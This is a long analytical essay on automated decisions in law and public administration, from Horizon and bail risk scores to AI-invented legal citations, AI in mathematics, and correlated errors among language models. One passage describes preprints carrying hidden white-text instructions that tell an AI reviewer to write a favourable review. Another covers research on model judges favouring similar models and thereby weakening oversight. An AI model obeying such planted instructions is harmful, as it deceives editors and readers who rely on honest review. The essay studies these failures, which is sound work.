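Fujitsu supplied the British Post Office with accounting software called Horizon. Subpostmasters, who run most branches as independent businesses, generally had to cover any shortfall in their accounts themselves. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office treated it as evidence that money was missing, and it prosecuted many subpostmasters. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) reports more than 900 convictions based on Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015.

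English law made these convictions easier. Until 2000, anyone who relied on computer evidence in a criminal trial had to show that the computer had been working properly, according to the Law Society Gazette's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules*. After parliament repealed the rule, courts presumed that a computer was working unless there was evidence to the contrary. The threshold for rebutting this presumption is low in principle, according to Counsel's *The presumption that computers are reliable*. But Fujitsu and the Post Office held the records that could have revealed a fault, so subpostmasters, much like Australians without payslips, had difficulty rebutting the presumption. Probable Futures, a research project on AI in law enforcement, therefore wants the prosecution to carry the burden of proof.

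Several hundred subpostmasters sued the Post Office together, and in December 2019 the High Court found that Horizon had contained faults that could cause shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed dozens of convictions in 2021, and parliament quashed most of the rest by statute in May 2024. The Post Office Horizon Inquiry (2025) called the effect on people "disastrous". The Morning Star's *Post Office Horizon scandal* (2025) reports the inquiry's findings that the affair may have led to more than 13 suicides and that senior people at the Post Office had known of bugs while maintaining that the data were always accurate.

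The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (January 2025) asked for views on changing the presumption. Simply restoring the old rule would make many ordinary trials longer, because prosecutors would have to prove that every device was working, from breath-testing machines to mobile phones.

| Case | Who could have corrected it | Who got it corrected | Time taken |
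|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Ministers and department heads; tribunal members, one debt at a time | Two women who sued, and the Solicitor-General | Over 4 years from the first pilots to the end of averaging |
| Dutch childcare benefits | The tax authority, parliament and the Council of State | Parents' lawyers, journalists, the Ombudsman and some members of parliament, then the Council of State | 14 years from the 2005 law to the change in case law |
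| Horizon | The Post Office, Fujitsu, and judges who could have demanded more evidence | Subpostmasters who sued together, then the appeal courts and parliament | 20 years from the first convictions to the judgment, 25 to the statute |

### How much of this applies to AI?

None of these systems resembled a current AI model. A person with a calculator and a set of payslips could have found the fault in Robodebt. The Dutch model did learn from examples, but it only selected people for a check. An official interpretation of a statute then caused most of the harm.

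More capable software could have avoided the worst errors. An AI agent today could read old payslips, notice that a student had stopped working in December, and phone everyone behind the 866,857 discrepancies. But the department averaged incomes even though its own officers had a better method, which found fewer debts. AI would have made careful checking much cheaper, though a department under pressure to find A$1.7 billion might still not have wanted to do it.

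In all three cases, people who disagreed with the computer had to disprove its result without the records they needed, and this problem does apply to AI. The people who were supposed to check the system relied on what its owners told them. The Ombudsman's report, the ministers' statements and the answers to journalists all drew on information from the same few officials, so this was a common-cause failure even though no software was shared.

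A modern system's mistakes could be harder to correct in one respect. Robodebt applied the same rule to everyone, so once the government had accepted that the rule was unlawful, it could work out whom to repay. A language model that weighed each file slightly differently might make far fewer mistakes, but a court would have no single rule to find unlawful. Somebody would have to go through the files again or show statistically that the model treated some group unfairly, and neither would establish whether a particular claimant's debt was real.

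### Judges who keep their own counsel

Anicker expects discretion to move from front-line staff to the people who set targets. Courts are a good place to check this, because American judges have worked with risk scores for years and can usually disregard them.

In 2011 Kentucky required judges to consider a risk assessment when they set bail. Release without payment became the default for defendants with a low or moderate risk, but a judge could depart from it by giving a reason. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) found that judges changed how they set bail, but the share of defendants they released rose only slightly, and over time they drifted back to their old habits. Missed court dates and offences before trial also rose somewhat with the extra releases. Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities once she allowed for regional trends. Because judges relied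 on the scores much less than expected, the reformers who predicted empty jails and the critics who predicted more discrimination were both largely wrong.

Stevenson had to compare periods before and after a law, when other things changed as well. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), by the statistician Kosuke Imai and colleagues, describes a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that avoided this problem. Court staff numbered cases in the order they came in. If the number was even, the judge received a printout with scores for the risk that the arrested person would miss a hearing, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. The scores used nine factors, all from the person's criminal record except age, and a formula turned them into a recommendation for or against cash bail. In the other cases the judge decided without the printout. Chance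 determined which cases came with a printout, so any systematic difference between the two groups of decisions should be due to it.

Seeing the scores hardly changed the judges' decisions overall, or what the arrested people went on to do. Judges may have become more lenient towards women and stricter towards men with high scores, but the evidence for this was weaker. A second paper, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), examined whether the recommendations made decisions more accurate. It counted a decision as a mistake if a judge required cash bail from somebody who would have stayed out of trouble without it, or did not require it from somebody who would have got into trouble without it. Seeing the recommendation did not reduce these mistakes, and following it automatically would generally have done worse than leaving the decision to the judge.

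The trial ran in one county between 2017 and 2019 and used a simple scoring system. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses its data to simulate judges who respond to scores in various ways, and shows that these responses can distort the estimated effect of the scores. For example, a judge who sees scores in half the cases may start to apply the same thinking to the other half, which would make the scores seem less influential than they are. *Triage Score* (2026) analyses a new trial in Utah and compares judges alone, judges with a score, and the score alone.

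### A more formal judge

A language model can write a whole judgment as well as score a defendant. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. The versions of the case varied in whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision agreed or conflicted with precedent.

GPT-4o's rulings depended strongly on precedent and not on sympathy, while the reverse was true of the human judges' rulings. Posner and Saran tried to prompt GPT-4o to behave more like the judges, but failed. A newspaper article reprinted in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post* suggests that the influence of "legally irrelevant" facts on the judges may show either their fallibility or their wisdom.

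The Dutch scandal makes it hard to choose between these. Judges caused much of the suffering by consistently applying a harsh reading of the law, whatever it did to the family in front of them. But a defendant who makes a bad impression has good reason to prefer a judge who isn't swayed by impressions. The experiment used one invented case and a model that is now several generations old, so it doesn't show how a current model would handle a tenant's appeal. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that Posner thinks AI is unlikely to replace judges soon.

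### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. Exceptions include decisions that the person has explicitly consented to or that are necessary for a contract. Even then, the person can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result.

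Companies seemed able to avoid this by leaving the final decision to someone else. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and passes the score to banks. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA to explain her score and delete data she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her a general outline of its method but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that the bank had made the decision. The bank's employee could say that a human had decided, but could not have explained the score.

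The European Court of Justice rejected this argument in December 2023. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the borrower could not get an explanation, because the agency would have no duty to give one and the bank would lack the information. In February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court added that people are entitled to an intelligible account of how the system used their data. A company that claims trade secrecy must let a court or regulator weigh its interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

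The ruling is valuable because it focuses on what people actually do with a score, since a signature does not make a decision human. But it leaves the difficult factual question of how strongly a lender has to draw on a score. The judges in Dane County plainly did not draw strongly on theirs. A loan officer who is free to depart from the score, but does so in 3 cases out of 1,000, is harder to classify, because the score may be very good or the officer may have stopped thinking about it. To find out which, one would have to look at cases where the score was wrong.

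### Invented cases in court

In 2023 two New York lawyers filed a brief citing several court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. The judge in the case, *Mata v. Avianca*, fined them and their firm $5,000. Newspapers around the world reported it, but other lawyers still filed AI-invented material. By November 2025 a public database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than 500 cases of such material in court filings, many of them from people representing themselves. In a claim before the English High Court that year, 18 of the 45 cases cited were fictitious. The court warned that lawyers who did this could face contempt proceedings.

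These numbers cover failures that somebody caught, which is moderately good news. Courts are well placed to catch them because looking up a citation takes minutes and the opposing lawyer has a strong interest in doing so. Better models also invent fewer cases, and some now check citations against a legal database, though a real case cited for a point it does not support is harder to spot than an invented one.

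The check can fail when judges rely on the parties to do their drafting. In Georgia, a lawyer apparently drafted an order in a divorce case that relied on two nonexistent court decisions, and the trial judge signed it. The ex-wife appealed, and in June 2025 an appeal court noticed the fictitious cases, set the order aside and fined the lawyer $2,500. If she hadn't been able to afford an appeal, the order would have stood. Later that year, two US federal judges admitted that their staff had used AI to draft rulings that the judges then had to withdraw because of errors.

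In a UNESCO survey (2024) of judges, prosecutors and others in 96 countries, 44 per cent had used AI for their work, but only 9 per cent said their organisation had given them guidelines or training. The sample was not representative. In 2024 a US appeal judge, Kevin Newsom, suggested that language models might help establish a word's ordinary meaning. *AI-Judicial Simulation* (Akdemir, Lim and colleagues, 2026) examines a more ambitious use, in which a model helps write the judgment while the judge keeps ultimate control and responsibility. How much control the judge keeps in practice depends on whether they form a view of the case before reading the draft. A judge who reads a persuasive draft first is more likely to find a wrong citation than to notice that they would have decided the case differently.

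### The predictions after Robodebt

Intensification fits these cases best. Officers had reviewed 20,000 files a year, while the new system sent 20,000 letters a week. The department was pursuing an old aim, but on a scale at which its mistakes overwhelmed the people who received them. The Dutch case fits less neatly, because the harsh reading of the law was older than the risk model. Automation helps explain whom the authority checked, but not why a missing receipt cost them their whole benefit.

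Absorption did take place, in that courts eventually rejected all three practices on legal grounds. It took so long because the people who might have acted earlier lacked the evidence or the power to do so. The Ombudsman had no honest evidence and could not give orders, tribunal members could only cancel the debt in front of them, and subpostmasters could not get the records. This is consistent with the idea that correction requires independent evidence, authority and time. The Council of State fits this less well. It had the authority and many years to use it, and the parliamentary inquiry found that the administrative courts knew what the policy was doing to people, although the tax authority seems to have kept its internal instructions out of the court files.

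Luhmann's theory is consistent with judges putting their reading of a statute before the harm it did. But after two years of press reports and questions in parliament, they reached the opposite conclusion from the same words. The theory could describe this pressure as an "irritation", a disturbance from outside the legal system, to which the law responded in its own terms by applying proportionality. This does not explain why the change came in 2019 rather than 2012.

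Courts and public administration provide more evidence about de-differentiation than finance, which was a weak test. As predicted, Australian officials relied on income averaging where it conflicted with the law. But they did so to meet a savings target, and they went to great lengths to hide the legal advice, which they would hardly have done if legality had stopped mattering. Horizon comes closer to de-differentiation, since courts convicted people based on a computer's figures, though they did so because of a legal presumption, which parliament can change.

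The evidence on whether automation centralises decisions is mixed. Welfare officers lost most of their discretion to the people who designed the scheme, though the designers never got the savings they wanted. Judges who were given risk scores kept their discretion. The difference probably depends less on the quality of the software than on whether its users can safely disagree with it. A judge is hard to fire and has the defendant in the room, whereas the welfare department told its compliance officers to send callers back to the website.

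Lawsuits and elections could still change what governments did, which is evidence against any claim that people had already lost their influence. Australia set up its Royal Commission after voters changed the government in 2022. In the Netherlands, though, the prime minister who had resigned over the scandal won the election two months later.

Kulveit and colleagues would point to who the victims were. The state needed very little from people on benefits, and under Robodebt it did not even need their cooperation. Workers can halt a factory by staying at home, but if someone ignored a letter from the department, the program raised the debt anyway. The subpostmasters are a harder case for this argument, because the Post Office could not have kept its branches open without them. That did not protect them, because the Post Office needed them as a group but prosecuted them one at a time, and it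 told many of them that nobody else was having trouble with Horizon.

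## What happens when AI output passes between science, politics and law?

A false shortfall in Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, began as an entry in a branch's accounts and became evidence of theft when prosecutors took it to court. Nobody there had to check it again, because courts presumed that the computer was working. Text from a language model can also pass from one institution to another without being checked again. A researcher may use a model to write a paper, a ministry to summarise it, and a judge's clerk to check what the ministry claims. Each assumes that somebody earlier was careful, and if all three use similar models, they may overlook the same mistake.

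### Mathematics papers since April

In April 2026, 4 per cent of new mathematics preprints (papers posted online before peer review) acknowledged using AI. By August the share was 25 per cent, and 6 per cent credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research, according to Abrishami's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*. A November Quanta Magazine article on authorship put the share at about half.

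These figures count what authors disclose. *On AI statements in mathematics papers* (De Bie, 2026) examined all 152 papers that appeared in two fields during one week of September. Authors reported using AI for the mathematics itself in 53 papers and only for things like language or figures in 8, and they stated in 6 that they had used none. The other 85 papers had no statement, so actual use was probably higher. Part of the rise since April may also be due to authors being more willing to disclose what they were already doing.

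The number of papers is growing too. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that the main preprint server received 42,000 new papers in October. If each went to two referees who spent five hours on it, checking that month's papers would take 420,000 hours, or about 2,600 people working full time for a month. But the growth is uneven. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *AI in journals, conferences, and submissions*, estimates that between a quarter and half of economics working papers showed signs of AI writing by the summer, but finds a smaller change in submissions to journals and conferences.

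Referees, too, can save time by using AI. In November 2025 *Nature* reported an estimate by Pangram, which sells software for detecting AI text, that 21 per cent of the reviews for a leading machine-learning conference were written entirely by AI. Earlier that year the newspaper Nikkei had found 17 preprints with hidden instructions, for example in white type, telling any AI that read them to write a favourable review. Such an instruction has no effect on a person who reads the paper, but it might bias the review of every referee who pastes the paper into a model.

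A program can verify every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language such as Lean, regardless of who or what wrote it. Most research has no comparable check. When Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude in November, the announcement was four pages long. The formal proof was an archive of 17 million lines of Lean, as Pagel (2026) describes in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*. Somebody still has to check that the formal statement expresses the theorem people care about, as Idrissi (2026) points out in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*. That is a much smaller job than reading the proof, which would take 590 days at a line a second for eight hours a day. Mathematicians can therefore know that the hypothesis is true long before they understand why.

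### Who signs for a result?

Readers use an author's name to know whom to credit and whom to ask when a step is unclear. Most publishers follow the Committee on Publication Ethics, which rules out AI tools as authors because they cannot take responsibility for a paper. Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, gives the same reason and adds that scientists who use such agents must supervise them, disclose what they did and answer for the result.

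The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed, also reserves authorship for humans. Some mathematicians refused to sign it because they thought an AI system that finds a valid proof should sometimes count as its author. One of the declaration's writers replies in *Quick clarification on authorship* that the declaration's position on authorship is political and does not follow from the concept of an author.

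Anthropic lists Claude as an author, according to Quanta Magazine, while OpenAI named only itself on a paper about a Paul Erdős problem concerning distances between points. *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), a post on a computer science blog, reports that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI defended this on the grounds that the whole company had achieved the result, not just the few people who prompted the model and checked the proof. This is a reasonable way to share credit, but it is less helpful to a reader who is stuck on a lemma and needs a person to ask.

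Volunteers are already doing some of the work that authors used to do. *No. 031*, an issue of a newsletter on AI in science, describes an online project in which volunteers repair unclear proofs and incomplete citations in OpenAI's October papers (Torres, 2026).

Incomplete citations matter because the ideas in a model's output come partly from other people. In September Anthropic said that Claude had independently made a biological discovery. An expert at the University of Copenhagen replied that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the finding matched its work, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Even if the match is a coincidence, such suspicion gives scientists a reason to keep unpublished results to themselves.

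### Is a commercial aim displacing understanding?

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Three days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, released *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and colleagues, 2026). More than 7,000 others signed it within a week.

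The medallists accept that AI can now solve major problems, but they object that companies treat such problems as a benchmark. For mathematicians, a solution was always a sign of a new idea, because solving a famous problem usually required one. Others then spent years discussing and simplifying the idea until a student could learn it from a textbook. If companies rush to announce solutions without a proper write-up, the problem is solved but others may never learn the idea behind it. Tao and the other medallists fear that a flood of quick true-or-false answers could leave mathematics with fewer new ideas.

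In Luhmann's terms, the medallists are objecting to a system that applies its own code, true/untrue, very fast. This is closer to intensification than to de-differentiation, since a theorem still has to be true. But the code does not protect understanding, because a theorem can be true even if nobody understands it.

Several mathematicians reject the medallists' argument, for different reasons. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) describes a spectrum from mathematicians who solve problems to gain understanding to those who seek understanding to solve problems. Gowers, a Fields medallist who has had early access to OpenAI's models but has never taken money from the company, does not want to tell the second group that their temperament is wrong. András Juhász of Oxford argues in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that people should preserve the human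 ability to understand mathematics, but not keep problems unsolved to protect a familiar way of working.

Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) contains two further objections. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind notes that mathematicians have long relied on theorems they have not fully digested, including one whose proof fills thousands of pages. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher, agrees with the medallists about understanding, but points out that universities hired people by the length of their publication lists long before AI, and writes that it would be strange to blame machines for being good at producing output that had been rewarded for decades.

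Doğan's point is hard to answer. It means that science already had another goal that competed with understanding, and that the companies have added money and speed to an old weakness. But the medallists are right that something has changed, because a person who wrote too many papers at least learned something while writing them. They also say that AI's ideas need willing mathematicians to develop them and fit them into the rest of the subject. For now, that need gives mathematicians influence. They would lose much of it if AI agents could build on one another's verified theorems without anyone explaining them first.

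In the autumn of 2026, mathematicians could still change a plan for using AI in their field. Quanta Magazine's weekly dispatch *Transformation* reports that students at the California Institute of Technology asked Anthropic for $1 million in computing credits so that 100 teams could attack open problems with AI. Anthropic agreed, and OpenAI pledged the same. Several thousand people signed a letter of protest. Both companies withdrew while the students and their critics were starting to talk, and about a month after the launch the two sides announced a new format without the companies. It concentrated on finding better proofs of old results, and some teams would spend two months writing up their work with mentors. A student event is much easier to redirect than a company's research programme, and Anthropic and OpenAI are still putting money into mathematics. They are co-funding a $15 million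 effort by the Simons Foundation that includes workshops on standards for evaluating AI in the field.

### References to papers that nobody wrote

Ministers cannot verify a theorem or repeat a clinical trial, so they rely on references and assume that scientists have tested the finding and that anybody can look it up. A language model can produce something that looks like a reference even when neither assumption holds.

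In May 2025 a US presidential commission led by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published the "MAHA" ("Make America Healthy Again") report on chronic disease in children, with more than 500 references. A week later the news site NOTUS reported that at least seven of the studies it cited did not exist. One was a paper on anxiety in adolescents attributed to the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes, who had not written it. Journalists also found "oaicite" in some references, a tag that OpenAI's software can leave in copied text. The White House called the errors formatting issues and replaced the references within a day. It did not say whether staff had used AI, so the tag is the main evidence that they did.

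The second case also involves the law. The Australian government paid the consultancy Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the computer system that penalises job seekers who miss their obligations. When the report appeared in July 2025, Chris Rudge, who teaches law at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited an absurd-sounding book by a colleague that Rudge had never heard of. The book did not exist, and neither did several other sources or a quotation from the judge in Deanna Amato's case, the lawsuit that had ended Robodebt's income averaging. Officials who wanted to know how the law limits automated welfare decisions were reading an invented statement of it. In October, Deloitte issued a corrected version, disclosed that it had used GPT-4o, and returned the last instalment of its fee, a little under A$98,000.

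The corrections took about a week in one case and three months in the other, which was quick compared with Robodebt. The officials who commissioned the reports could have checked the references before publication, but a news site and an academic checked them afterwards. Like the invented cases that lawyers have filed in court, the errors were easy to find once somebody looked.

In both cases the government also said that the substance of the report had not changed. This may be true, but it is not very reassuring, because a conclusion that stays the same when the studies behind it turn out not to exist probably did not come from those studies. Officials chose references to fit policies long before language models, which only make this easier. Luhmann would not have been surprised that politicians used science on political terms. The more practical loss is that a long list of references no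 longer shows that somebody did at least some research.

### An AI minister and an AI law

Governments have also announced that AI will help them make laws and decisions, but they have often done much less than they announced.

In April 2025 the cabinet of the United Arab Emirates approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office. The plan was to connect federal and local laws with court judgments and public services in one database, so that an AI system could track the effects of each law and suggest amendments. The government forecast that this would make lawmaking 70 per cent faster. But a faster draft is an improvement only if somebody has time to find its errors. Legislators who receive AI drafts faster than they can read them will depend on the people who configured the system, or on another model's summary.

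Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced in September 2025 that an AI system called Diella would become the minister for public procurement and make tenders "100 per cent" free of corruption. Diella was already an assistant on the government's website, helping people obtain documents. The decree that followed made Rama responsible for setting up a virtual minister, so a person remained answerable and Diella did not legally become a minister. In December, anti-corruption prosecutors had the director of the state agency that developed Diella placed under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders. Whatever the outcome of that case, software cannot keep procurement honest if the people who build it and supply its data are dishonest.

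In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed a law written by ChatGPT. Councillor Ramiro Rosário had asked the chatbot for a bill to stop the city charging residents to replace stolen water meters, and he revealed the bill's origin only after it became law. Its origin made no legal difference, because a statute gets its force from the vote, regardless of who drafted it. Councillors could read and judge a short bill about water meters themselves. They would have had much less control over a 900-page bill if their own staff had used the same model that wrote it to look for problems.

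### Do different models make different mistakes?

Whether that matters depends on how much AI systems' errors overlap. People often assume that a second model from another company provides a second opinion.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. Two good models will agree most of the time because both are right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both models in a pair had answered wrongly and measured how often they had chosen the same wrong answer. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options, pairs of models chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average across the 71 models tested, compared with a third for random guessing. In a second set, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for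 guessing.

Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. A buyer who picks the two best products may therefore get a less independent second opinion than one who picks two at random.

The researchers also used 20 models to rate 60 CVs for 30 jobs, and then simulated employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose at random, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview (0.75²⁰). When the employers used models to choose, about 20 per cent got none, though some of these people may have been unsuitable. In a further simulation, where each employer hired one person, applicants who found work got jobs they liked better if all employers used the same model, because the favourites had several offers to choose from. Employers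 did best with the latest models, although these shared more errors than randomly chosen ones, so a more diverse set of models could leave employers worse off if it included worse models.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, asked what happens when one model judges another. They started from a measure of how far two models agree beyond chance:

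similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

If two models are each right 90 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, they should both be right on 81 per cent of questions and both wrong on 1 per cent, for an expected match of 82 per cent. If two such models instead match on 91 per cent, their similarity is 0.09 ÷ 0.18, or 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this measure by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by accounting for each model's confidence.

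The researchers then had nine models mark 39 other models' written answers to 8,707 difficult questions, without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to themselves. The effect weakened after the researchers accounted for real differences in ability, but it persisted for every judge. One Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model 71 per cent correct and a larger Llama model 67 per cent, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version, by 51 per cent to 41. Leading models' mistakes also became more similar as the models became more capable.

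Studies in other fields support the same conclusion. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 91 per cent. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98 per cent of questions, but a vote could not identify which one. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) calculated that ten copies of the same model, forecasting together, were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Using copies of one model is a more extreme case than using several companies' models, but an office does this when it runs ten agents on one subscription.

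These measurements may overstate how much the models depend on one another. Two students can independently choose the same tempting wrong answer to a trick question. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that whether models agree too much depends on how much agreement one expected, and that an expectation that ignores the difficulty of each question will exaggerate their dependence. This objection applies especially to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. When something unlikely happens, all sensible forecasters are wrong in the same direction, even if they worked independently.

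Human experts also share mistakes, as when Dutch judges upheld the same harsh reading of the childcare law for years, and it would help to know how often this happens. Most of the models in the two 2025 studies are also several generations old, and answering multiple-choice questions is not much like reviewing a bill. Still, two models that overlook the same error give a ministry no safeguard against it, whether they missed it because they had similar training or because it is hard to see.

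### Three reviewers and a shared blind spot

Suppose a flawed study reaches a referee at a journal, an analyst in a ministry and a clerk in a court that is reviewing the ministry's decision. All three use AI to check it, and each misses 10 per cent of serious errors. If their misses are independent, the chance that an error gets past everyone is:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1 per cent

Now suppose that 30 per cent of each reviewer's misses have a common cause, such as a misconception that all their models picked up in training. Whenever this cause is present, all three miss the error together. The remaining 7 percentage points are independent, as before. The chance becomes:

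0.3 × 0.1 + 0.07³ ≈ 0.03, or 3 per cent

Of 10,000 serious errors, about 300 would now get through instead of 10, although each reviewer is as good as before. Adding more reviewers of this kind hardly helps, since even with ten, 3 per cent of errors would still get through. Engineers use the same kind of calculation for a nuclear plant's backup pumps, which can all fail in the same flood.

Even a mediocre reviewer helps a great deal if he or she is independent. Suppose a person replaces the clerk's model and misses 30 per cent of errors, for reasons unrelated to why the models miss them. About 3.5 per cent of errors get past both remaining AI reviewers, and the person misses 30 per cent of those, so about 1 per cent get past all three. A person who is three times as likely as the model to miss an error is therefore more useful as the third reviewer, provided he or she reads the study before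 seeing the models' reviews.

Shared errors can also be acceptable if the AI reviewers are accurate enough. If three AI reviewers each missed only 2 per cent of errors, and half of those misses had a common cause, about 1 per cent of errors would get past all three. Three independent people who each missed 25 per cent would let through 1.6 per cent.

The 30 per cent in the example is an assumption, and none of the studies provides a measurement to replace it. Kim and colleagues measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, but the calculation depends on how often both are wrong on the kind of document that referees and officials read. The calculation also assumes that the common cause always affects all three reviewers and that no reviewer is influenced by earlier reviews. But the analyst knows that the study has passed peer review and may therefore read it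 less carefully, which would make errors more likely to get through even if everyone used a different model.

Almost nothing is known about how often this happens in real institutions. Courts and ministries rarely publish which models their staff use for which tasks, and nobody has traced how often an error missed by one institution's AI also gets past another's. Kim and colleagues note that New York City requires companies to have their hiring algorithms audited, but that little research has examined what happens when many firms use the same one. The invented references don't show how often errors get through, since they became public because somebody caught them. A ministry could learn more by planting a hundred known errors in draft reports, sending the drafts through its usual checks, and counting how many errors remain.

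## Can society push back through the systems themselves?

Robodebt's income averaging ended after two women took the government to court, and Deloitte corrected its report because an academic did not recognise the title of a colleague's book. People who sue, campaign or ask awkward questions play little part in the argument for gradual disempowerment. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) treats this as a reason to doubt that events will unfold as argued.

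### A decline without opponents

Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, examines the argument of Kulveit and colleagues and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who expects many smaller harms from AI to accumulate until society collapses. Both describe only feedback loops that make the danger worse. For example, an AI company's profits pay for lobbying, which brings looser rules and more profits. A realistic scenario would also include loops that slow the process down. The same company's lay-offs might anger enough voters that they elect a government that makes further lay-offs harder.

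Jedlička thinks such loops are missing because both accounts treat technology as the main force in history and people as onlookers. He also blames their reliance on theories that describe society as a set of interacting systems. Sociologists have long criticised such theories for neglecting conflict, and this criticism applies to Luhmann at least as much as to Kulveit and colleagues.

People respond to what they believe AI is doing, which may differ from what it does. Jedlička compares this to a bank run, in which a rumour of bankruptcy leads customers to withdraw their money and so bankrupts a sound bank. If a company blames AI for lay-offs that had another cause, the people it laid off may still campaign against AI. Jedlička can imagine two hostile camps forming, with "AI-loyalists" whose income depends on the industry on one side and people who have lost work or independence on the other.

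His historical examples are better evidence that people resist new machines than that resistance works. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the factories kept their machines. Hollywood's screenwriters did better in 2023, winning a contract after 148 days on strike that bars studios from requiring them to use AI. But the studios still needed writers, so Kulveit and colleagues could cite the same strike as evidence that people have influence as long as others depend on their work.

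### Reacting to an event that has not happened

Writers on AI use "technological singularity" for a threshold beyond which AI would advance explosively and transform society. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for a sudden break in society's development that people cause because they expect the technological singularity. For example, if voters in ten states believe that superhuman AI is two years away and stop the construction of new data centres, their reaction to the prediction may help prevent that AI from ever arriving.

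A social singularity requires a reaction strong enough to redirect how companies develop AI, how people use it or how governments control it. Protests and slow legislation are not enough. Jedlička doesn't specify how much redirection is needed, so almost any large political quarrel about AI could later qualify. The concept would be easier to test if researchers decided beforehand what to count, such as cancelled data centres or withheld models.

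Jedlička leaves the outcome open. A government that suppresses a revolt may strengthen the existing order for decades, and gradual disempowerment might continue for a long time before an uprising interrupts it. He also warns that past societies may have corrected themselves through luck, so their success doesn't guarantee that future ones will. His objection makes gradual disempowerment look less inevitable, but Kulveit and colleagues had not claimed it was inevitable and wrote that people could still intervene.

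### Why noticing may not be enough

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people may notice what is happening and still fail to stop it, because any firm or country that holds back loses ground to its competitors. As AI becomes more useful, limiting it means giving up more, and people gain more by evading the limits.

In July 2026, senior staff from several leading AI companies signed a statement that acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and called on the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. The signers understood the danger and held influential jobs, yet they did not think their own employers could safely slow down alone.

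But governments and trade associations have often suspended competition, as Scharpf pointed out in his debate with Luhmann. Whether they can do so again depends on how courts, parliaments and stock exchanges respond to worries about AI.

### Too little reaction, or too much

Luhmann wrote about a similar difficulty in *Ecological Communication* (1986), a book on whether modern society can respond to the environmental dangers it creates. Dying fish have no social effect until people communicate about them, and even then people in each function system react only to what its code and programmes let them register. Luhmann called this selective reaction resonance, after the way a wine glass vibrates only at certain pitches.

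Suppose a paper mill is poisoning a river. The mill's managers react if the poison raises their costs or drives away customers. A court reacts if the mill has exceeded its permit, and the opposition reacts if it can blame the government. But if the mill keeps to its permit, sells its paper abroad and employs half the town, the poisoning may continue even though everyone knows about it.

Luhmann thought society could also react too strongly, because a response in one system can set off larger ones in other systems. If parliament responds to a photograph of dead fish by closing every mill on the river, thousands of families may fall behind on their mortgages, and the local bank may fail.

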